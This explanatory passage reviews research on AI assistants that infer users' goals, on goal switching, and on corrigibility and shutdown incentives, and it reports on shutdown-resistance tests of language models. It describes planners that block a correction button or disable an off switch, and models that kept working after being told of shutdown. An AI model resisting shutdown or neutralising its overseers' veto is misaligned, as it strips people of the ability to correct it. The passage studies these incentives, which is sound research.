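Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the rewards were too noisy for it to learn to guess the design and act on its guesses at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO assistant was rewarded only for the blocks it placed itself. The researchers point out that training it this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the player away from blocks it could place.

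AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, in which a neural network guides the tree search and the built-in rules supply the result of each move. An assistant has no such rules to consult, because both the player's next action and the reward depend on the hidden design. AssistanceZero therefore trains the network to predict them, and the search works as follows:

1. It picks a promising action for the assistant.
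2. It samples the player's next action from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the network's predictions of the design.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, estimates the future reward from there, and uses the result to revise its estimates of the earlier actions.

For each of the 1,100 locations, the network gives a probability for each of the ten block types, or 11,000 probabilities in total. Since the reward counts blocks one at a time, these are enough to calculate the expected reward of an action without listing all $10^{400}$ possible houses.

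Switching off the search after training made no difference to the results (80.2% completed, again with 158 actions from the player), because the network had already learned from it which actions to prefer. In a smaller test, however, a version of the network that couldn't remember earlier steps gave almost no help, presumably because the evidence about the design is spread over everything the player has done.

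### Simulated players and real ones

The researchers compared eight simulated players with real people. Players trained purely to maximise reward built too fast, completing at least 99% of the house in 10 minutes when real people completed 80%, and they predicted people's next actions poorly. Players trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, and the best completed about 41%. A method called piKL uses tree search to improve on an imitation model while staying close to it. The version trained on all the recordings completed 75% in 10 minutes and predicted actions nearly as well as pure imitation.

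Assistants trained with the reward-maximising players did worst, and those trained with piKL players did best overall. With its piKL partner, the chosen assistant cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. For comparison, the researchers trained a network to predict a builder's actions without seeing the design, then fine-tuned it to imitate a human assistant, roughly as companies train language models. This assistant reduced the player's actions by about four.

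In a study of sixteen people, each completed a practice round and then built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who, like the assistants, couldn't see the design. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

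Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant has built the walls of a house too high. The player breaks a single block from the top layer, and the assistant breaks the rest of that layer, although nobody wrote a rule for this. A player who wanted the block would be unlikely to break it, so its removal is strong evidence that the player doesn't want a block there. The assistant probably infers that the rest of the layer is unwanted because houses with lower walls are much more common in its training data than houses missing one block from an otherwise complete layer.

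Inferring the user's goal from their actions improves on the designs in which a person has to spot an error and rewrite the objective. But a designer still had to supply the set of possible houses, their probabilities and the simulated players. The study also displayed each participant's house as a transparent blueprint, so participants had no reason to change their minds about what to build.

### A robot that no move can correct

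The player could fix the walls because Minecraft lets people break blocks and gives them plenty of time to respond. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a game in which the user can't make such fixes. The game starts with two blocks in a stack. The user places a block, then the robot places the last one, and each goes either beside the stack or on top. A low shape needs both blocks beside the stack, while a tall shape needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

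Suppose the robot reads actions literally, assuming that the user moves as if building alone and always makes a correct move. A user who wants the low shape must place the block at the side. A user who wants the tall shape could start with either move, so the robot gives each a probability of ½. If $b$ is the robot's initial probability for the low shape, then after seeing a block go to the side it is

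$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For $b = 0.2$ this gives one third, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely, places its own block on top, and finishes the tall shape. If the user places the block on top instead, the robot concludes that they want the tall shape and finishes it by adding a block at the side. The formula reaches one half only when $b$ is one third, so if the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the tall shape, a user who wants the low shape has no move that will get it.

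More confidence in the user's competence doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes the user never makes a mistake. The same kind of limit applies whenever every good move for one goal is also a good move for another. The example depends on excluding some moves, such as placing a block far away. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider these extremely unlikely under either goal, and note that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and do nothing. A user in a real workshop could also take the last block off again.

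### Reading moves as signals

The repair is for the robot to assume that the user chooses moves with the robot's reaction in mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in stages. They begin with the literal robot and suppose that it usually, but not always, makes the move it considers best. Then they calculate what a user would gain from each move if that robot placed the last block. With $b = 0.2$ and their standard setting for the robot's reliability, the expected scores are:

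| Shape the user wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A user who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place the block on top, because doing so removes the robot's doubt and makes a mistake less likely. A user who wants the low shape still does better by placing the block at the side. The improved robot assumes that users choose their moves this way, so it takes a block on top to mean the tall shape and a block at the side to mean the low one. It then builds the right shape, however strongly it favoured the wrong one at the start.

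The argument works only if the literal robot occasionally fails to make the move it considers best. If it always made that move, it would finish the tall shape whatever the user did. Both of the user's moves would then be equally good for either user, so neither could serve as a signal.

The improved robot can do worse than the literal robot if people don't use their moves as signals. Suppose one user in five wants the low shape, and those who want the tall shape choose their first move at random because the order makes no difference to them. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and satisfies 80% of users. The improved robot satisfies everyone who wants the low shape but only half of the others, or 60% of users overall. It matches the literal robot if half of the users who want the tall shape deliberately start on top and the rest still choose at random. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac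 argue that reading moves as signals is still valuable because it gives users more control over the outcome. That is true of users who know, or quickly learn, how the robot interprets their moves. The validation used only the block game, without human participants.

The researchers prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in "action-separable" games, where every goal has at least one move that signals only that goal and the user loses nothing by making it. A short algorithm checks whether a game qualifies. The Minecraft game doesn't qualify because it has about 20,000 actions and $10^{400}$ possible houses, so each house can't have its own move. The player has to reveal the design gradually. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games with partial signals to future work.

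### When the goal changes partway

In all these games, the goal never changes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the reward parameters as "static", and each Minecraft episode has one house. This assumption makes it very hard for the assistant to detect when the user has changed their mind.

Suppose a machine assumes that a user has one fixed goal, either A or B, and starts with even odds. The user takes an action favouring their current goal with probability 0.8 and one favouring the other goal with probability 0.2. Each action favouring A therefore multiplies the machine's odds on A by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After 20 of them, the odds are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion to one. If the user then switches to B, the machine at first treats the actions favouring B as mistakes, because it assumes the goal can't change. Each one divides the odds on A by 4, so it takes 20 to return to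 even odds and a 21st to favour B.

To derive an update that allows for a change, let $\theta_t$ be the user's goal at step $t$ and $h$ everything the machine saw earlier. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta_t\mid a_t,h)\;\propto\;P(a_t\mid\theta_t,h)\,P(\theta_t\mid h)$$

If the user's action depends only on the current state and the current goal, the first factor is $\pi_H(a_t\mid s_t,\theta_t)$, as before. If the chance of a switch depends only on the goal the user had one step earlier, we can find the second factor by adding up the ways in which the user could have arrived at $\theta_t$:

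$$\tilde b_t(\theta)=\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\theta_{t-1}=\theta')\,b_{t-1}(\theta'),\qquad b_t(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi_H(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,\tilde b_t(\theta)$$

So the machine first blurs its old belief to allow for a switch, then updates on the new action. With two goals and a 5% chance of a switch at each step, a probability $b$ for goal A becomes

$$\tilde b = 0.95\,b+0.05\,(1-b)=0.05+0.9\,b$$

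before the machine takes the next action into account. If that action favours A, the new probability is $0.8\tilde b/(0.2+0.6\tilde b)$. The highest level this can reach and stay at is the solution of $0.54b^2-0.49b-0.04=0$, which is 98.3%.

| Actions seen | Odds on A, fixed goal | Probability of A, 5% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 favouring A | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 98.3% |
| Then 1 favouring B | 275 billion to 1 | 78.1% |
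| Then 2 favouring B | 69 billion to 1 | 43.2% |
| Then 3 favouring B | 17 billion to 1 | 16.4% |
| Then 21 favouring B | 1 to 4 | 1.7% |

Two contrary actions are enough, even after 2,000 actions favouring A, because the blurring limits the odds to 19 to 1 before each new observation. The same change would help the robot whose user wrote reward functions for coffee on five mornings and then one for tea. It would bring tea on the sixth morning, because the evidence favours tea by 55 to 1 and the odds for coffee beforehand would be at most 19 to 1.

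However, the machine also responds to slips. A user who still wants A has about a 49% chance of taking two contrary actions in a row at some point in the next 20 actions. Each time, the machine would briefly favour B, whereas a machine that assumed a fixed goal would hardly change its estimate. If the work for B undoes the work for A, this could be worse than reacting slowly.

The assistant's designers also have to choose the chance that the user switches goals at each step. *Agents and Devices* (2018), a paper on recognising goal-directed behaviour, cites evidence that people often change goals midway and uses a chance of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. This falls to about 5% after 20 steps and about 0.5% after 200, at which point it would take four contrary actions to favour B in the two-goal example. A falling chance suits users who become more settled over time, but someone who has worked on a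 house for hours can still decide to change the roof.

None of this shows what AssistanceZero would do if a player changed their mind about which house to build. Its network learned from episodes in which the house never changed, so training didn't teach it that a player's earlier actions may no longer reflect their current goal. Training with occasional switches might teach it this, although the simulated players would have to switch in the way people do. The problem becomes more complicated if the assistant's own behaviour can cause the switch.

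### Working out when the user switched

Assuming a constant chance of a switch ignores when switches tend to happen. Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER 2.0*, instead estimate this chance from movement. Their system helps the operator of a wheeled robot with an arm, for example in nuclear decommissioning, by predicting which area or object the operator is heading for. They describe the same trade-off, in which a system that assumes a constant goal gets stuck on the first target, and one that detects switches too readily keeps changing between targets.

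Their solution is a neural network that uses the last three seconds of motion to estimate whether the operator has just changed target. As evidence of a switch builds up, the system gives older evidence less weight relative to recent motion. The training data came from 175,000 simulated movements. Whenever the simulation required a change of target, a language model picked the next one from a list and gave a reason. In simulated tests, the network detected 96.9% of switches between areas and 99.1% of switches between objects within half a second. In 20 recordings of a real robot arm, the new system settled on the right target earlier than the old one 65% of the time. Across all 20, it was 1.73 seconds earlier on average.

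Discounting old evidence can also discard useful information. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew will still need the vegetables. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a kitchen robot to handle such changes. It is programmed with 30 recipes and many ways of making each. The robot treats the goal as unchanged as long as some set of the person's past actions, together with the latest ones, fits a recipe. When no set fits, it infers that the goal has changed and looks for earlier actions that could also belong to a new recipe, preferring those that many recipes share.

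The robot also acts to make the person's next action more informative. Since no step can be repeated, it does steps that are useful in many recipes and leaves the more distinctive ones to the person. It can therefore help before it has inferred what the person is cooking.

In simulations covering all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, this robot identified the new goal sooner than a robot using the blurred update derived above. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detecting switches, because the other robot used only a short history and didn't try to draw out informative actions. In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers started a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait, putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new robot detected the switch quickly, while the other struggled until the final step. Both robots could choose only among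 recipes they already knew, so neither could have followed a cook who invented a new one.

### Helping without guessing the goal

If guessing the user's goal is so difficult, an assistant could try to be useful without doing it. One proposal is to have it maximise the user's empowerment, which is roughly how much the user's actions affect what happens next. Suppose a kitchen has a coffee machine and a kettle, and a trolley blocks the way to the kettle. A robot can move the trolley without knowing which drink the user wants, and this still helps if the user changes their mind.

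*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines this influence as the mutual information between the user's action $a^H$ and a later state $s^+$, given the present state $s$:

$$I(a^H;s^+\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$

The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over time. If the user is equally likely to turn left or right but the trolley sends them to the coffee machine either way, the action reveals nothing about the outcome, so the value is zero. Removing the trolley raises the value to one bit. In larger environments, the method estimates the quantity by training networks to predict later states with and without the user's action as input, then comparing the two predictions.

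The method relies on the user's current behavior, so it can miss options the user hasn't needed yet. If the user has always turned left for coffee, the value is zero whether or not the trolley is there, so the robot gains nothing by moving it. When the user wants tea for the first time, the way is blocked. An older definition avoids this by using the greatest influence the user could have through any behavior, which would be one bit for a clear kitchen regardless of habit. It is harder to calculate and also counts options the user may never want.

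*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a link between empowerment and reward. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the discounted sum, $\mathcal{J}$ the user's average reward over all possible goals, and $\beta$ a measure of how reliably the user picks good actions. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that users' goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that every state is reachable. A real user's goals are much more concentrated, and a good average over all possible goals may not help a person with one particular goal.

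The experiments used simulated people. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, the empowering assistant scored higher in all three layouts than an assistant that inferred the reward.

| Kitchen layout | Empowering assistant | Assistant that infers the reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

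In the cramped room, an assistant that tried to infer the reward did worse than one that acted at random. This shows that a poor estimate can badly mislead an assistant, but the result covers only one method of inference, and the experiments didn't include AssistanceZero. In one episode, the empowering assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then followed its partner's lead and added another, although finishing a second pot that was nearly full might have been quicker.

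*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code, and describes empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward function. This proxy doesn't go out of date when the user switches from coffee to tea, but *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that older measures of empowerment ignore people's limited rationality, whether they achieve their goals, and how to weigh the power of several people against each other. Its alternative uses a model of how people behave given their goals, and combines their power across the population and over time.

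People also choose to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple whose assistant shouldn't hinder them from having a child, even though they will then be less free to travel. If the office user wants to get rid of the old coffee machine, a robot that maximises only the user's empowerment may have a reason to leave it there.

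## Planners that can be switched off or given a new goal

If a robot brings the wrong drink, its user can press a button to stop it or change its goal, as long as the button still works. Most of the remedies described so far rely on this kind of correction. The café owner issues a new proxy, and the Minecraft player breaks a block that shouldn't be there. But a capable planner can predict a correction just as it predicts a closed corridor, and it may score higher if the correction never comes.

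Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents. They study a shutdown button because it is the simplest case. A button that gives the planner a new goal raises the same difficulty, because both buttons stop work on the old goal.

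### Why a fixed objective resists replacement

Suppose the office robot expects 10 points for delivering coffee, ignoring the cost of steps. With probability $q$, the user will press a button that changes the goal to tea. The robot can block the button at a cost of 1 point. The planner compares the two options using the coffee reward, under which a trip for tea is worth nothing:

$$\text{leave the button alone: } 10(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{block it: } 10-1=9$$

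Blocking scores higher whenever $q$ is above 0.1. If the user has a 30% chance of switching to tea, blocking scores 9 and leaving the button alone scores 7. The robot reaches this result without any survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Soares and colleagues argue that almost all agents of this type have a reason to preserve their goals. Even an agent that knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal has this reason, because it scores the change by its current goal. A penalty for blocking the button may not help, since the search would then favour any way of keeping the old goal that the penalty's author hadn't described. The problem arises only if the planner can interfere and its world model predicts what interfering would achieve. Simpler machines meet neither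 condition, so an ordinary off switch works on them.

A planner that learns its reward function can have the same defect. Suppose the earlier robot, which averaged a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of tea into rewards of 7 and 3, is about to see the user open a cupboard, which will reveal the right drink. If the robot scores the future by its current estimate, learning the answer lowers its expected score. After looking, it will bring coffee, worth 7, with probability 0.7 and tea, worth 3, with probability 0.3, for an average of 5.8. If it ignores the cupboard and brings coffee, it is sure of 7. The robot would therefore give up as much as 1.2 points to avoid finding out what the user wants.

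The solution is for the planner to score each possible future by the goal that would be correct in that future, as the robot did when it gained by asking which drink to bring. The planner would then give up as many as 3 points to get the information, instead of giving up points to avoid it.

Another option is to have the planner ignore future changes to its goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, which estimates the value of each action as if the agent will always act optimally from then on. Such an agent effectively disregards the possibility that someone will change its software or policy. In the coffee example, it plans as if $q$ were zero, so it would not give up a point to block the button. But it also has no reason to prepare for the change. It would throw away the tea if that saved half a point, and if the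 quickest route to the coffee machine happened to disconnect the button, it would take that route.

### Compensating the planner for the change

The second design includes the button in the planner's calculations but makes the planner indifferent to whether anyone presses it. Armstrong (2010) proposed the idea in *Utility indifference* for an AI whose operators keep explosives ready in case it turns against them. Indifference removes the reason an ordinary AI would have to seize the detonator.

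The simplest version gives the coffee robot a fixed reward $r$ if the user presses the button. If $r$ is 4 and $q$ is 0.3, leaving the button alone yields 8.2 and blocking it still yields 9. If $r$ is 15, the robot gains when the user presses the button, so it might misbehave on purpose to make the user press it. A reward of exactly 10 works until the value of the task changes. If a second order made the trip worth 20, the robot would again have a reason to block the button.

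Soares and colleagues therefore examine a payment that adjusts itself. The planner takes an action $a_1$, observes $o$, which shows whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action $a_2$. Let $U_N$ be the normal objective and $U_S$ the objective that should apply after a press. The combined objective is

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

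$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]$$

The first part of $f$ pays the planner what it would have expected without the press. The second part takes away what it expects to earn under $U_S$. Its expected score is then the same in both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a_1]=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]$$

The probability of a press no longer appears in the robot's expected score, so the robot won't give up even a hundredth of a point to change it. After a press, the robot maximises $U_S$, because $f$ doesn't depend on the second action. The same algebra holds whether $U_S$ rewards shutting down or bringing tea.

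However, the planner has no incentive to preserve its ability to pursue $U_S$, because the term $f$ compensates in advance for any loss. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes any extra effort, the agent won't do it, however harmful a runaway machine would be according to $U_S$. The coffee robot would likewise throw away all the tea to save a tenth of a point. If the user then pressed the button, the robot would accept tea as its goal but have none to bring.

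The planner may also try to get the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the normal objective is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A planner that just watches the coin expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives 10. The planner behaves as if the device could stop the coin from landing tails. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they consider it harder to give the planner a reason to keep the button working.

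Simpler versions of the compensating reward are fragile. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined one that compensates the machine only once it reaches the place where the button works. The machine goes to the button and accepts shutdown if going elsewhere yields slightly less reward, but never goes to the button if going elsewhere yields slightly more, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

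The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a related proposal to train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, while still preferring better runs to worse ones of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to run longer. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that these agents would forgo large rewards. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, or five if it presses a button. A trained agent would choose each length half the time, even if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins. The method may also do little for changes of goal. Switching the robot from coffee to tea needn't shorten its working day, so it could still prefer a full day of coffee to an equally long day that ends with tea.

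### The off-switch game

Neither design gives the planner a reason to seek the user's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supply one by making the planner uncertain about the user's goal, as in an assistance game. In their model, a robot can take an action worth $U_a$ to a person, who knows this value although the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

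A person who never makes mistakes allows the action exactly when $U_a$ is at least 0. Deferring to them is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)]$, while acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$ and not acting is worth 0. Since $\max(U_a,0)$ is never less than either $U_a$ or 0, deferring is at least as good as both alternatives. It is strictly better if, given the robot's beliefs, the action could turn out good or bad.

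For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A perfect judge lets the good action through and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the judge gets each kind of case wrong with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.7(1-e)\times 10-0.3e\times 20=7-13e$$

This still beats acting unless the judge is wrong more than 46% of the time. The result changes if the robot is already confident.

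| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Judge's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 1 | 7 |
| 70% | 5% | 1 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.70 | 9.90 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.70 | 9.799 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.70 | 9.395 |

At 99% confidence, the judge can prevent a loss of 20 in only one case in 100, and mistakenly stops a good action in about five. The robot defers only if the error rate is below about 2%. More generally, if the action is good with probability $p$, gains $g$ when good and loses $l$ when bad, deferring beats acting when

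$$\frac{e}{1-e}<\frac{(1-p)\,l}{p\,g}$$

The benefit of deferring comes entirely from the connection between the person's decision and the value of the action. If lightning were as likely as a person to trip the switch, waiting would gain the robot nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this precise for a robot whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of value $U_a$, and $C$ the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

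$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU_a}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The first term is large if the robot is unsure of the action's value and the person's decisions follow that value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because it also has to choose which action to propose, and an artificially uncertain robot chooses badly. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when more actions were available, which suggests that deference would reduce usefulness more in complicated tasks.

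### When the planner has learned enough

In the table, a robot that is 70% confident defers to a judge with a 5% error rate, but one that is 99% confident does not. A robot becomes more confident by learning about its user, which an assistance game encourages. Once it has learned everything it can from the user, it has no further reason to defer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, call this the *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*.

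The problem can begin before the planner has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. Suppose the robot with 70% confidence could give up 0.1 point to prevent a shutdown, study the user in some other way, and then judge the action with a 1% error rate. That would be worth 7 − 0.13 − 0.1 = 6.77, compared with 6.35 for deferring to the user now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person's decision the only source of information about the goal in their game, and they warn that other sources could give the robot a reason to disable the switch, learn and then decide.

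Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't help. If the user's behaviour contained no evidence about the goal, the robot would have no reason to leave decisions to the user either.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that a planner that has correctly learned what the user wants will do it, so it no longer needs to defer. This is a good reply if the learning procedure works. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained the disagreement in a comment on the post *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach*. Many researchers want corrigibility as a safeguard in case the learning procedure is wrong, and uncertainty about the goal can't provide one once the planner has learned all it can from the evidence. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with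 paperclips in people's favourite colour. It wants to learn the colour, but no answer would make it reconsider the paperclips.

The argument also assumes that the goal stays the same. A planner that allows for changes never becomes completely certain of the goal. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of a switch at each step, its confidence levelled off at 98.3%. With the payoffs used here, a robot with that confidence would defer to anyone with an error rate below about 3.3%. For a robot that assumes a fixed goal, this threshold falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. Allowing for change therefore preserves some deference, but the robot still would not defer to the judge who is wrong 5% of the time.

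### Obedience to people who make mistakes

A robot is sometimes right to refuse an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control if its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child turns on manual mode by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in the paper that the best possible robot follows every order only if the person giving them is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it can do better by inferring what the person wants from all their orders and sometimes disobeying the latest one. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best ones available.

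The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose the café's planner considers only goals that concern drinks, and the owner tells it to clean the counter. None of those goals would make this a sensible order, so the planner treats it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots missing a relevant feature obeyed less than they should, while robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more. They therefore recommend giving the model too many features rather than too few. They also recommend a simpler way of estimating the goal, which is to pick the one that best explains the orders so far. A robot that does this follows almost any first order, and if it can't, that is a sign that its model is missing something.

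Carey shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the user's preferences. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot scores the bad outcome as +54. This robot is still uncertain about the user's preferences, but it calculates that the risky action is better whatever they are. If the user tells it to stop, it updates its beliefs correctly and carries on. The error leads to a loss of 50 points in 5% of cases, an average of 2.5, which is more than the robot can ever gain.

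Carey then programs the robot to obey every stop order regardless of its beliefs. The user can now ask for the safe action and stop any robot that starts on the risky one, which earns an average of 0.9 points. But if the faulty robot has a route that avoids the button, it takes it. Carey concludes that stopping should depend on a small module that engineers can check rigorously, and that the rest of the system should have no reason to remove the module and some small reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could probably fit within an assistance game.

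Milli and colleagues proposed a test for faulty models, in which the robot obeys at first and takes over only if it can predict the person's orders accurately. Carey points out that a faulty model can pass. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the test, takes over, and then carries out the bad action.

### Misleading signals and private information

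Even a robot with no programming errors has to consider that a person's answer may not reflect their preferences. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like a certain hotel. On average, booking it outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so a 1.2% chance of a misleading answer makes asking the worse option. People mishear each other, lie and deceive themselves, and an assistant that ignored this would be bad at tasks that involve understanding people.

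Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A planner gains, or at least loses nothing, from free information if it keeps all its options open, maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But deferring means giving up the option to go ahead after a refusal. In the last row of the table, a refusal would lower the robot's confidence from 99% to about 84%, and going ahead would still be worth about 5.2 points, so a robot that kept that option would go ahead anyway.

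The conditions under which a planner values information may not hold either. Exact updating is too slow for most realistic problems, and a planner that accounts for the chance that its own updating will fail can rationally refuse free information. A planner that gives extra weight to the worst case can also refuse it, because the evidence might be misleading. The cautious planners that kept a robot off the lava could therefore have a reason not to ask questions.

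Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable beliefs should sometimes ignore a bad signal, just as the car should ignore the child. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from objectives that nobody could write correctly. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about its user, someone has to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard as writing the objective correctly.

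*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the AI and the person each know things the other doesn't. Their best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown, even though the person is fully rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the AI defer less often.

### How much these incentives matter

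*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) applies the fixed-objective calculation to systems with benevolent goals. Suppose a system promotes the welfare of a million people, ten of whom can override it. Its goal gives it a strong reason not to harm the million, but only a weak reason to respect the authority of the ten. Even if neutralising their veto destroyed all of the ten's welfare, total welfare would fall by only one part in 100,000. Under Clark's assumptions, the system gains if neutralising the veto secures more than that share of its goal.

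One of those assumptions is that the system assigns no value to human correction, either as evidence about the goal or as a check on its own mistakes. Clark says that the result would change without this assumption, and that a system uncertain of its objective would defer under the conditions of the off-switch game. It is an open question how many real systems have objectives this settled. Clark also says that an incentive does not by itself predict what a system will do, since the system may have no worthwhile way to act on it.

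Thorstad is more sceptical, at least about using such arguments to predict an existential catastrophe. Self-preservation helps with many individual goals, but an agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the others. Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it kept running. Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what the agent prefers. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. An urgent request from a person is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

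This reply relies on the agent treating the request as evidence, so Carey's and Neth's objections apply to it too. Thorstad argues more broadly that nobody has shown how often trained systems would meet the conditions of these proofs. Tests on existing language models give some evidence of how such systems behave, but not of which of the three designs they resemble.

### Shutdown tests on language models

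In a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad describes, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

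The models had been told to finish the problems and had not been told to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to accept it, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction was to allow shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining that they could comply by simply asking for the next problem. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have come from unclear instructions, although Grok 4's results show that an explicit instruction wasn't always enough.

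*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a wider range of situations. The researchers took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

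Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real sessions between developers and coding agents). The researchers also ran the first two benchmarks without the signature check. In another test, they hid 32 unauthorised stop requests in files and data that each model read during its task. The right response to these requests was to keep working. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

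| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
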